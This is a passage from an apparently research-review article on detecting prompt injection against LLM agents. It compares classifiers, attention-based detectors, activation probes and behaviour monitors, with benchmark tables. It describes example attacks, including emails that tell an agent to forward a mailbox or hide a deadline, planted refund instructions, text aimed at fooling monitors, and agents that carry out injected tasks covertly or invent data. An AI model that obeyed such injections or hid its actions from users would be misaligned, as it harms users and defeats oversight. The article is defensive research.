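The obvious reply is to tell the classifier what the task is. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, do this without using the protected model's internals. Their detector judges a document one sentence at a time. Let q be the user's request, s the document and sⱼ one of its sentences, and let φ turn text into an embedding. The detector computes

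φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without sⱼ),

which measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and document together. A classifier receives this difference along with the embedding of the sentence alone, and the software deletes any sentence that the classifier labels malicious. The researchers report that this beat earlier defences on three agent benchmarks, by keeping agents more useful, stopping more attacks, or both.

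AlignSentinel also changes the labels. Jia and colleagues compare each input with the *higher-priority instruction*, which is the system prompt when the user is the suspect and the user's request when a tool output is. They then sort inputs into three classes:

- an input with a **misaligned instruction** tries to override the intended task;
- an input with an **aligned instruction** is consistent with that task;
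- a **non-instruction input** neither reinforces nor contradicts it.

The forwarded-mailbox email belongs in the first class, the grammar tool's advice in the second, and a message saying the office closes at five in the third.

AlignSentinel gets its evidence from attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token should influence the one it is processing. A model has many attention heads, arranged in layers, and each head assigns its own weights. The detector works in four steps:

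1. It runs a model on the higher-priority instruction s and the input x.
2. For each token i in x and each token j in s, it collects the attention weight from i to j in every head of every layer. These weights form a vector, zᵢⱼ.
3. A small neural network, f, converts each vector into a more useful set of features, and the software averages the results over all pairs: h = (1/(|x|·|s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ f(zᵢⱼ).
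4. A final layer turns h into a probability for each of the three classes.

An email of 200 tokens and a request of 20 tokens form 4,000 token pairs. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair has a vector of 1,024 attention weights. Jia and colleagues found that attention to the higher-priority instruction was weaker from inputs with misaligned instructions than from other inputs. An earlier detector, Attention Tracker, also uses this effect but averages the weights from a few chosen heads, whereas AlignSentinel learns from all of them. A simpler version of AlignSentinel averages the vectors before the network processes them, which loses some detail and usually gives slightly worse results.

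Existing benchmarks had almost no aligned instructions, so the researchers used GPT-4o to write a new benchmark covering ten agents in each of eight fields, such as coding and shopping. In each field, they trained on eight agents and tested on the other two. The table gives the range of results across the fields. The "text-only classifier" is a DeBERTa model trained on the same examples but given only the input.

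| Detector | Direct: false positives | Direct: missed | Indirect: false positives | Indirect: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0–1% | 95–100% | 0% | 70–100% |
| DataSentinel | 18–66% | 31–73% | 0–48% | 0–31% |
| Text-only classifier | 0–25% | 0–72% | 0–3% | 0–17% |
| AlignSentinel | 0–1% | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

The text-only classifier is the most informative comparison, because PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel weren't trained on this kind of data and PromptGuard 2 is designed to detect a narrower kind of attack. It caught every indirect injection in five of the eight fields. Many of these attacks may be easy to recognise in this benchmark. In one example, a user asks for shoe coupons and the tool's response proposes a resale scam, which would look suspicious whatever the user had asked for.

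The text-only classifier did much worse on direct injections, where the correct label depends more on the system prompt. For instance, if the developer of a coding assistant forbids infinite loops and the user says that they are acceptable, nothing in the user's statement is malicious by itself. AlignSentinel's large advantage on direct injections is good evidence that context helps when the label depends on it.

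The third class seems to matter less than the context. Jia and colleagues also trained a version with only two classes, misaligned and everything else. It flagged at most 4% of harmless tool outputs and missed at most 3% of attacks. With three classes, both figures were at most 1%. Most of the three-class version's remaining errors confused aligned instructions with non-instruction inputs, which does no harm because the detector lets both through.

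AlignSentinel also worked fairly well on IHEval, other researchers' benchmark of conflicting instructions, where it missed no conflicts in tool outputs and 4% to 10% of those in users' messages. The researchers then attacked it with software that optimised injections to fool both the model and the detector. The detector missed 5% to 8% of these attacks, up from zero, but the attacks' success rate against undefended models fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. Evading the detector again weakened the attack, though the test used one automated method with a limit of 50 steps per attack.

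AlignSentinel compares a tool output only with the user's request, so it could treat an instruction as aligned when it serves the user but breaks the developer's rules. The compliance email is a harder case because its instruction seems to support the user's request. Although attention may reveal a conflict between two texts, it can't show that the compliance system belongs to a thief.

### Judging by written rules

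A trained classifier's definition of an attack is hidden in its weights. *AgentWatcher* uses a language model as a monitor and gives it explicit rules, which a developer can read and change. The monitor also receives the user's task and the agent's response or proposed action.

The software first shortens the text the monitor has to read. It measures the attention from the tokens of the agent's action to each part of the context, finds the three most influential passages and keeps them with some surrounding text. With the default settings, this leaves about 630 tokens of a long context. The monitor, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, then reasons briefly, gives a verdict and copies out any injection it finds.

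Ten rules describe what counts as an injection, such as text that asks for something beyond the task or poses as a system message. Under further rules for agents, an instruction isn't an injection if the agent needs it to complete the task or if it comes from a source that the user named. For example, if the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, the monitor should accept the instructions in it.

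The next table gives the paper's results for several defences on 200 AgentDojo cases, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The ranges cover two kinds of attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% |
| PromptGuard | 40% | 13% |
| DataSentinel | 70% | 13–14% |
| PromptArmor | 73% | 14–15% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 6–8% |
| AgentWatcher | 71% | 0–1% |

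PromptArmor's developers had found no successful attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so the ranking depends partly on how the researchers set up each defence. AgentWatcher's result seems to depend little on its more elaborate parts. Without the step that selects influential passages, the attack success rate was still at most 1%, and without the monitor's special training it was at most 2%. Most of the protection seems to come from giving a small model the task, the response and a good set of rules. But none of the paper's comparisons removes only the task or only the response, so they don't show how much each contributes.

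Attackers can also write text aimed at the monitor, such as a false definition of prompt injection placed beside the attack. On a code-completion test, four tricks of this kind and two automated attacks succeeded 3% to 9% of the time against AgentWatcher, compared with 21% to 60% without a defence. Each check took about 8 seconds, so the AgentWatcher paper recommends using the monitor only before risky actions.

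AgentWatcher preserved less normal work on AgentDyn, the benchmark with more helpful instructions. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 48% of its tasks. In one failure, a user called Emma asked her agent to buy a pencil set. Her inbox contained a harmless email from Alice, asking Emma to buy her a light bulb and giving a password so that Emma could pay from Alice's account. The agent was only checking a one-time code, a necessary step in buying the pencils, but the monitor flagged Alice's email as an injection.

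Alice's email has nearly every sign of an attack. The paper concludes that such a message can be inherently difficult to classify without knowing whether to trust its source. But the agent didn't need to know whether to trust the source, because Emma hadn't asked it to do favours for Alice. It could leave the light bulb alone and carry on buying the pencils.

The rule about named sources causes the opposite problem. A user who asks for a summary of today's emails has named those emails as a source, so the rule, read literally, would make the monitor accept the emailed instruction to forward the mailbox. Other rules require the monitor to flag that instruction, so it has to decide which rule matters more. A more precise rule would distinguish permission to read a source from permission to obey it, but users rarely say which they mean.

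### How far the objection reaches

The objection is strongest against a general-purpose classifier that ignores the task. Such a classifier can still catch attacks that openly try to take control, but it can't separate aligned from misaligned instructions when the wording is the same. Examining inputs is still useful, since AlignSentinel handles many of these cases by comparing the input with the intended task.

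Input classifiers lose some of their advantages when developers supply them with context. A detector that needs to know the assistant's task can't judge an email once for every assistant that might read it. If it also needs the response, as AgentWatcher does, it can't run until the model has read the suspect text and responded, which brings it much closer to behaviour monitoring.

AgentWatcher's monitor has access to the agent's response but still classifies the input, because it is instructed to report any injection it finds, even if the agent completed the task correctly. It should therefore raise an alarm in case B, where the assistant ignored the attack, as well as in case C. To get an alarm only in case C, a developer would have to make the monitor check whether the agent's action followed the injected instruction.

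## Do signals inside the model show an attack's presence or its success?

A defender who wants an alarm in case C but not in case B could use an internal-state detector to look inside the assistant's model after it has read the emails. These detectors use numbers the model already computes, so they can often give a warning before the assistant writes a word or calls a tool.

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations at the last token of the prompt are especially useful because they draw on everything before them and determine how the answer begins. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers fit the probe's weights on labelled examples without changing the model. Other detectors, such as AlignSentinel, use attention weights to see which parts of the prompt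 the model is drawing on.

Like behaviour monitors, these detectors examine the model itself, but researchers usually train them like input classifiers, on prompts labelled by whether they contain an injection. A probe trained this way learns whatever in the activations best indicates that an injected instruction is present, even if the model will ignore that instruction.

If the assistant chooses its words with some randomness, any detector that finishes before the answer starts can at best estimate how likely the assistant is to obey. The same inbox may lead to case B on one run and case C on the next, but the activations at the end of the prompt are the same both times, so the detector has to give both runs the same score.

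### Probes that look for an added task

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, argue that trying to define an instruction, or a malicious one, would be too difficult and error-prone. Their detector, TaskTracker, instead measures how outside text changes what the model is about to do:

1. The software puts the user's request u into a template that asks the model to list the requests it will now carry out, and records the activations at the last token, a(u).
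2. It does the same with the request and the outside text x together, which gives a(u, x).
3. It subtracts one from the other: Δ = a(u, x) − a(u).
4. A linear probe classifies Δ as clean or poisoned.

With ordinary emails, the model should still list only the summary and the deadlines. An instruction to forward the mailbox may lead it to add a third item, and the activations shift before the model writes any of the list.

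Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on harmless trivia questions and everyday instructions inserted into Wikipedia paragraphs. They tested it on jailbreaks, malicious requests and programming tasks, none of which it had trained on. On each of six models, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layer.

Two further experiments help show whether TaskTracker detects an attack's presence or its success. Both used a version that converts the two sets of activations into embeddings and measures the distance between them. In the first, GPT-4 checked which injected tasks the models had carried out, and the distances were comparable whether or not a model had obeyed. In the second, Mixtral 8x7B had to summarise real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions that it should not follow. The average distance was 1.15 when the prompt said only that the text was a conversation,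 and 0.54 when it strongly warned the model to ignore instructions in the text. For comparison, clean texts averaged 0.55 and poisoned ones 1.57. TaskTracker therefore seems to detect only instructions that the model treats as addressed to itself, whether or not the model obeys them.

*PIShield* (2025) uses a simpler probe, which reads a model's activations at the last token of the outside text. Zou, Liu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 texts, half of them with an ordinary instruction inserted, and kept the layer that worked best. On average it flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injected ones. But the model isn't given the user's request, so the probe can't compare an instruction with the intended task. PIShield is therefore an input classifier built on a larger model's activations, and it would presumably flag an instruction that fits the user's task, such as a step in a manual,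 as readily as an attack.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on agents in AgentDojo. They use "exposure" to mean that the latest tool result contains an injection, whatever the agent does next. They trained on eight combinations of environment, attack and system prompt, and tested on sixteen others in which all three were new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test combinations.

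Two of their results suggest that the exposure signal reflects the text more than the agent's decision. Probes trained to predict whether the attack eventually succeeded had an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.891 on new settings, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure probes. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because an attack's outcome can depend on later turns. They also gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of other models at work. Its probe did about as well as each of those models' own probes, although Qwen3-8B had no part in their decisions. This could help a defender whose agent runs on a closed model, but it would detect only an attack's presence, not its success.

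### Attention and borrowed authority

Other detectors measure something closer to an injection's influence. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) noticed that certain attention heads shift from the original instruction to the injected one when an injection works, which they call the distraction effect. The kinds of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction.

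Not every head behaves this way, so the software first selects the ones that do. It takes 30 harmless sentences, makes a second copy of each with a blunt injection added, and records how much attention the last token pays to the original instruction. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of that attention in one head, with N for the normal sentences and A for the attacked ones. The software keeps the head if

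(μ_N − 4σ_N) − (μ_A + 4σ_A) > 0,

so that the normal and attacked sentences are far apart even after allowing for a lot of variation. For a new prompt, it averages the attention to the instruction I over the set of selected heads, H:

FS = (1/|H|) Σ A_h(I), summed over every head h in H.

FS is the focus score, and the software raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Suppose three selected heads give the user's request 50%, 60% and 70% of their attention when the emails are harmless, so the focus score is 0.6. If an injection cuts those shares to 10%, 15% and 20%, the score drops to 0.15.

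Hung and colleagues call the method training-free, but *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that selecting the attention heads requires labelled examples. It also questions whether a detector should rely only on attention moving away from the instruction.

A detector can use a model's attention without measuring whether an attack influenced the model. Rennervate, the detector in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025), uses the attention from the words of the response to each token of the outside text. Its training labels mark which tokens belong to an injection, so it learns to find injected text, which the software can then delete. Its developers give "Please print Yes" as an example of an instruction it should catch.

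Role probes work differently again. The probe that Ye and colleagues built learns only from role tags around identical text, and never from attacks. For each token t with activations h_t, it gives a probability for each role, such as

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t).

If a sentence in an email has high Userness, the model represents a stranger's words much as it represents the user's. The first section's results on data leaks used this measure. The same study also measured how closely the model's internal representation of forged reasoning, text written to look like the model's own thoughts, resembled that of its real reasoning. Gupta and Tembey report that the success rate across 626 attempts using forged reasoning rose from 9% at the lowest level of resemblance to 90% at the highest.

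### Five detectors on successful and failed attacks

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey compared PIShield, Attention Tracker, a role probe and an exposure probe on the same prompts. They added a fifth detector based on the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method that translates activations into words the model may be about to use. This detector looks for words such as "injection" and "fraud" and relies partly on the first 20 tokens of the response. None of the five detectors had information about which attacks had succeeded, and the researchers fixed every score before splitting the attacks by outcome.

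Each prompt contained a short task and a block of text marked as external content. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the 2,000 attacks on each model from the same 1,000 harmless texts, with the attacks split by outcome as in the first section.

| Detector | Qwen: all | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: all | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
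| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker and PIShield have almost the same overall AUROC on Qwen, but Attention Tracker is much better at detecting successful attacks and PIShield is much better at detecting failed ones. The same difference appears on Gemma, where the Jacobian lens detects successful attacks barely better than chance.

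Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for a model both to recognise and to refuse. Their examples fit this. In one failed attack on Qwen, meeting notes contained a crude demand to drop all rules and reveal hidden instructions, and the model declined, offering a summary instead. In a successful attack, a support ticket included an "internal note" asking for administrator addresses instead of a summary, and the model invented some.

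A presence detector can therefore mislead a defender when it raises no alarm. If PIShield protected an assistant built on this Qwen model, it would miss successful attacks more often than failed ones. Attention Tracker would be better for deciding when to stop the assistant, but it would miss more of the failed attacks. Its score doesn't measure success alone, because most failed attacks score higher than most harmless texts. The study set no thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms any of the detectors would raise in use.

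A detector's training label doesn't fully determine which attacks it detects best. Like PIShield, the exposure probe was trained on presence labels, but it did better on successful attacks. In AgentDojo, Dong and colleagues had another model rewrite injections until they worked, and kept 500 successful runs against each of two agents. The exposure probes still had AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on these runs, which shows that a model's activations can reveal an attack very clearly even when it succeeds. The results are weak evidence about deliberate evasion, because the attacker was trying to manipulate the agent, not evade the probe.

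The obvious way to predict whether an attack will succeed is to train a probe on attack outcomes. Gupta and Tembey cite a study that did this, *BASIS* by Qin and colleagues (2026). Its presence detector separated attacks from clean prompts perfectly, but ranked a successful attack above a failed one only 71% of the time. A probe trained on outcomes did so 95% of the time, averaged over six models and four tasks.

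Gupta and Tembey changed some of the methods in the October comparison to fit their test, so the results apply to these versions and don't rank the originals. They gave PIShield the whole prompt instead of the outside text alone, measured how much that text resembled a system message instead of a user's, and trained the exposure probe on multi-turn agents before applying it to single prompts. The results also cover only two models of similar size, with reasoning turned off and one prompt format that marks the outside text more clearly than many real applications do. Both researchers work at Operant AI, a security company, though none of the five methods is their own.

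The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording. The strengthened attacks that replaced some failed ones ended by presenting the injected instruction as the one to follow. They make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so Attention Tracker could be reacting to the added text. On Qwen they make up only 7%, yet the gap between Attention Tracker's two scores is about the same size, so the replacements probably aren't the main cause of the gap. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in length, source or type of attack could still contribute.

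### Recognising an attack without resisting it

Dong and colleagues studied what an agent does after its activations reveal an injection. They took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. They then had GPT-5.4 read the agent's reasoning and next action.

| What the agent did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
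| Didn't mention the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

In nearly half the turns, the agent described the problem and still failed to defend against it. A detector that searched the agent's reasoning for signs of recognition would have found them in 438 turns, but concluding from them that the user was safe would have been wrong in 298 of those turns. In the 196 turns where the reasoning didn't mention the risk, the activations still contained a warning.

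These turns come from two of the hardest attack settings and a fairly weak model, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. An undefended turn is also not always a compromise. Dong and colleagues used safe turns to predict that an attack would eventually fail, with a precision of 92.9% and a recall of 47.8%. Those figures imply that the attack also eventually failed in about 142 of the 494 undefended turns.

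A model can detect an attack and still comply with it, because it may learn to detect attacks and to resist them at different stages of training. Dong and colleagues ran the test on two base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, and the probes had AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. Predicting text well probably requires a model to detect when a passage changes from describing something to giving orders, but it doesn't require the model to resist those orders. A model has to learn to resist them later, when it is trained as an assistant, and the researchers think this training sometimes fails to connect what the model has detected with what it does.

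They tested this idea by using the probe to trigger a reminder. When the probe's score passed 0.5, the software started the agent's reasoning with a short note that it had read untrusted content and should do only the user's task. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Across six models, the share of ordinary tasks completed never fell by more than six percentage points. Giving the reminder at every turn protected the agents about as well, but on Qwen3-8B it cut the share of tasks completed from 66% to 54%. The share was 69% when the probe triggered the reminder.

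Even with the reminder, some attacks succeeded. Dong and colleagues found 108 such runs out of 4,260 at various thresholds. One agent had to find a well-rated French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. With the reminder at the start of its reasoning, it restated the request and picked the right restaurant, but then used the email tool to send its notes to an outside address. Often the agent's reasoning correctly distinguished the user's task from the injected one, but its tool call still followed the injected one.

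The probe may detect something different in the more resistant models. Dong and colleagues wrote 128 possible descriptions of what it might be detecting, such as "a tool result appears to contain malicious instructions". They measured how strongly the model agreed with each description on thousands of prompts and compared the answers with the probe's scores. In the three models that attackers manipulated least often, the best-matching description was about injected instructions influencing what the model was about to do. In most of the others, it was about the content itself. With only eight models, this could easily be a coincidence, but it fits the view that a warning helps most when it concerns the model's own next step.

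### Traces of a jailbreak

Jailbreaks also leave traces inside the model. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) collected activations from several models as they read jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They used tensor decomposition to reduce the activations to a few underlying patterns, then trained a small classifier on the patterns from each layer. This let them identify the layers in which jailbreaks looked most different from harmless prompts.

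They then used the profile to interfere with the model. For each new prompt, the software scored the layers and skipped those with a strong jailbreak signal. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. The researchers chose a version whose safety training had already been removed, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of their method.

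That choice also limits what the signal can mean, because a model without safety training has little resistance for a jailbreak to overcome. The classifier was mainly recognising a kind of prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis say that a layer's signal doesn't show that the layer causes the jailbreak. Skipping layers is closer to a causal test, because it changed the model's behaviour. But a model with missing layers might fail to comply because it works less well. Losing 6% of harmless prompts would also be a serious drawback for a public chatbot.

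### Length, position and other shortcuts

As the last section described, a probe can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Fomin also trained a classifier on the model's internal features to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A probe could also rely on length, because injected prompts are often longer than clean ones.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on a model that operates websites by looking at screenshots. The probe detected malicious instructions displayed in a banner with an AUROC of 0.998. They then changed only the banner's contents, keeping its size, position, font and colour, and tested whether the same probe could distinguish the malicious banners from the new ones.

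| Banner compared with the malicious one | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Blank rectangle | 0.990 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Scrambled characters | 0.489 |

The probe couldn't distinguish a malicious instruction from gibberish. It had apparently learned to detect a banner full of text, although the result for harmless instructions is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning. The test set had only 20 tasks, so the true figure for gibberish could plausibly be from 0.33 to 0.65.

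Li and colleagues tried to detect injections in a page's text without using the model. They used four numbers, including the prompt's length and how much longer it was than its clean version. These separated attacks from clean prompts perfectly, while the probes scored only 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score is partly built into the test, because the length difference is zero for every clean prompt by definition, and a real defender has no clean version to compare. But the result shows that this kind of test can't establish that a probe detects more than surface differences between prompts.

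Long documents can also cause false alarms. Zou and colleagues ran several detectors on two collections of long, clean documents. Attention Tracker flagged 99% and 98% of them, but none of the clean texts in four collections of mostly short ones. A long document spreads attention over more tokens, so the share left for the user's request can fall without any attack. An email assistant with a full inbox would face this problem. TaskTracker flagged 86% and 71% of the long documents. PIShield flagged at most 2%, probably because its training data included clean texts of up to 10,000 words.

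The studies also point to tests that could exclude these explanations:

- **Try to do without the model.** If length and position alone predict the label as well as the probe does, the probe's score proves nothing.
- **Replace the attack with matched harmless text.** The replacement should have the same length, place and format. Li and colleagues did this for banners but didn't have exact matches for text.
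- **Hold out whole sources.** Dong and colleagues also tested a probe on two other benchmarks and got an AUROC of 0.965. They found that small training sets encouraged shortcuts and that larger ones reduced the gap between training and test results.
- **Keep the content and change its role.** Abdelnabi and colleagues compared texts containing a question addressed to the model with texts that included the same question as ordinary prose. TaskTracker's AUROC was 0.618 at the first layer and 0.997 at a later one, so the later layer must have been using more than the topic.

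None of these tests is enough to show that a detector predicts an attack's success. To show that, a researcher would need to give the same model the same injected text under different tasks or warnings, so that the model obeys it in some cases and ignores it in others, and check whether the detector's score changes with the outcome. Abdelnabi and colleagues came close when they varied the warning about the ChatGPT conversations, but they measured only the activations, not whether the model obeyed. Gupta and Tembey recommend that future work use matched attacks and alter the model's internal computation to see whether its behaviour changes.

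## Which manipulations leave behaviour looking normal?

A behaviour monitor can only detect a manipulation that changes something it checks. The best objections to monitoring behaviour come from cases like C and D. In case C, the assistant may forward the mailbox and also write a perfect summary. In case D, it does exactly what the user asked but still gets the deadline wrong.

### Doing the task, and doing only the task

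Some attacks are easy to notice because they stop the agent from doing the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company's automated attacker found. A user asks a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's CEO a resignation letter. It never writes the out-of-office reply, so even a monitor that checked only whether the agent had done its task would raise an alarm.

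*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks partly by whether they disrupt the user's task or preserve it. If the agent had resigned on the user's behalf and also written the out-of-office reply, that simple monitor would not have flagged anything. The monitor needs to check whether the agent did *only* the task. Known-answer detection has the same gap, because a detection model that repeated the key and then started on the injected task would pass.

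Models may also follow an inserted instruction much more often when they can still answer the user than when they must abandon the question. In one researcher's preliminary experiment from 2026, models looked something up with a tool, such as the weather in Boston, and the result contained an extra instruction. One version was to include a marker string somewhere in the answer. Another, in a similarly calm tone, was to reply with only the string. Models complied with the first in 85 of 96 trials (88.5%) and with the second in 33 of 96 (34.4%). They complied with a more forceful version of the second 38.5% of the time, so tone seems to have mattered little.

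The 88.5% probably overstates the danger. Adding a meaningless string does the user no harm, and the scoring counted any appearance of the string that the model didn't flag, which is almost exactly what the instruction asked for. The string was also an obvious test artefact, and some models reasoned about what the tester wanted to see. The experiment ran only six trials per model in each condition. In a more realistic part of the experiment, customer-support agents had a tool for issuing refunds, and a support ticket contained a planted instruction to refund $500. The agents issued the refund in 34 of 144 trials (24%). The direction of the main result is easier to believe than its size. Leaving the task intact also helps an attacker because the user then gets no hint that anything went wrong.

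The reply to this objection is that an action check examines each proposed call separately, so it can flag an unrequested refund even when the agent's answer is good. *DefenseComposer* (2026) separately records whether the attack reached its exact goal, whether the agent completed the user's task, and which tool calls changed something outside the conversation. The record of calls also captures attacks that the agent only partly carried out, but it can't serve as an alarm by itself, because an update the user requested and one the attacker wanted may use the same tool.

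The check is harder to apply to words. If a summary of today's emails ends by recommending a particular accountant, the monitor has to determine whether the recommendation reports something in the emails or was added to benefit someone.

### Nothing amiss in the reply

Most users judge an agent by its final reply, which may not mention an injected action. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) examined 2,087 agent runs in which an injection had succeeded. They call a success overt if the final reply reveals the injected task or its effects, and covert if it doesn't. Whether a success was overt depended largely on what the agent did next. The agent finished straight after the injected action in 71% of overt runs, while in 68% of covert runs it went back to the user's task before finishing. Their explanation is that an agent's reply tends to describe the last thing it did.

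*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. In one, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complies, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

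About 3% of the 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Roughly 16% of attempts on Gemini produced the harmful action, and in about half of those the reply also passed the judge. On Claude Opus 4.5, the reply passed in about a quarter of the attempts that produced the harmful action. A monitor that read only the replies would therefore have missed many compromises, though far from all. The success rates are an upper bound, because the organisers had asked for the vendors' filters to be turned off and let attackers see the whole conversation before writing anything.

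*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a statistical monitor that could pick up subtler traces of manipulation in a model's replies. The monitor learned what the model's normal responses looked like and flagged those that deviated from them. It did fairly well on its first test, with an AUROC of 0.82, but its false positive rate rose to 92% on a realistic variety of inputs. Harmless answers to different questions presumably differ from each other at least as much as a manipulated answer differs from a normal one.

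Yin then compared each response only with the baseline for the prompt that produced it. This cut the false positive rate to 30%, and the monitor still detected every strong attack. But this comparison would be hard to make for an email assistant, because each morning's inbox is new and has no baseline. Even a 30% rate would mean about 300,000 false alarms a day on a service handling a million inputs daily.

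The monitor detected 60% of covert executions, where the model carried out the injected instruction but left no trace in its output, whichever features it used. But one set of features had doubled the false positive rate to about 60%, so with those features the monitor would have flagged covert attacks about as often as harmless responses. These are rough figures from a short case study of one model family, and Yin doesn't give the sample sizes. Yin also leaves open whether covert execution could be detected from the model's activations. The exposure probes that Dong and colleagues tested suggest that activations often reveal at least the presence of an attack.

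This is evidence against monitoring replies, but much weaker evidence against monitoring actions. If an agent marks an email as read without mentioning it, the application still has a record of the tool call. Dziemian and colleagues note that such logs are too long and complex for most users to inspect, but software can read them.

The deadline scenario shows what action checks can still miss. Marking a message as read is a routine part of handling email, so a lenient check might allow it. Leaving the message out of the summary isn't a tool call, so there is no action to check. To notice the omission, a monitor would have to repeat the assistant's work by reading the inbox, including the attacker's email, and working out what a good summary should contain.

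### True to the task, wrong about the facts

In case D, the attacker feeds the model false information but leaves its instructions unchanged. *MINE* (2026) distinguishes poisoning a model's sources, which alters the answer, from injection, which alters the task. The poisoned model still does what the user asked, so a check on instruction-following detects nothing wrong. The more closely the model follows instructions, the more reliably it passes on the error.

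An injected instruction and altered data can produce the same wrong answer. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, an assistant reports a $500 invoice as $50. If an injected instruction caused the error, a monitor could detect it by comparing the report with the invoice. If the attacker had changed the figure on the invoice, the report would match it and the comparison would not reveal the error.

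Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, tested several defences against false facts. A small Qwen model answered factual questions from passages, some of which the researchers had corrupted with disinformation supporting a wrong answer.

| Defence | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 81% |
| PromptArmor | 91% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 91% | 81% |
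| PromptGuard | 83% | 74% |
| DataSentinel | 80% | 44% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% |

PromptArmor and PIGuard made no difference. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but the model then answered no questions correctly even when there was no attack, presumably because the detector flagged almost everything.

DataSentinel almost halved the attack success rate, which is odd because *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) argues that this kind of detector cannot flag a text that makes a false claim but gives no instruction. Some of the reduction may come from flagging passages indiscriminately, because DataSentinel also lowered the model's accuracy on clean passages by 11 percentage points. Some of the attack passages might also have worked like instructions, since Geng and colleagues say only that such attacks *may* contain no explicit instruction.

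False claims in a model's input don't always change its output. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a test in which eight code-review models reviewed code containing planted comments that claimed it had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the models' verdicts. A code-review model can check such a claim against the code itself, whereas an email assistant can check a deadline only against other emails.

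This suggests checking the sources instead of the model, for example by looking for agreement among them. *MINE* mentions two defences, RobustRAG and Astute RAG, that isolate or consolidate the passages a model has retrieved, so that one poisoned passage has less influence on the answer. That could help when several independent sources cover the same fact and most are accurate, but it can't help when only one email gives the deadline.

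Another way is to check who is making the claim, but on the open web a defender often can't tell. *SearchInject* (2026) screens search results before the model reads them, but its defender couldn't reliably tell who owned a page or where its content came from, and had to use the overlap between sources as a stand-in. Email is easier, because a company can usually verify which of its own staff sent a message. A source check could then reject a stranger's claim that the deadline has moved, but it would still accept the same claim from a dishonest colleague or a hijacked account. Chang and colleagues also warn that ignoring untrusted sources altogether can lose information the task needs. For example, the real deadline may appear only in an email from a new client.

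A biased review is even harder to detect, because an opinion can't be checked against a correct value. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for help choosing an apartment, and a listing that tricks the assistant into recommending it whatever the user prefers. A monitor could check the recommended apartment against any maximum rent the user had set, but if the user had asked for friendly neighbours, most of the evidence would come from the reviews, and the monitor would have no better evidence than the assistant.

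### When the user hasn't said what obedience means

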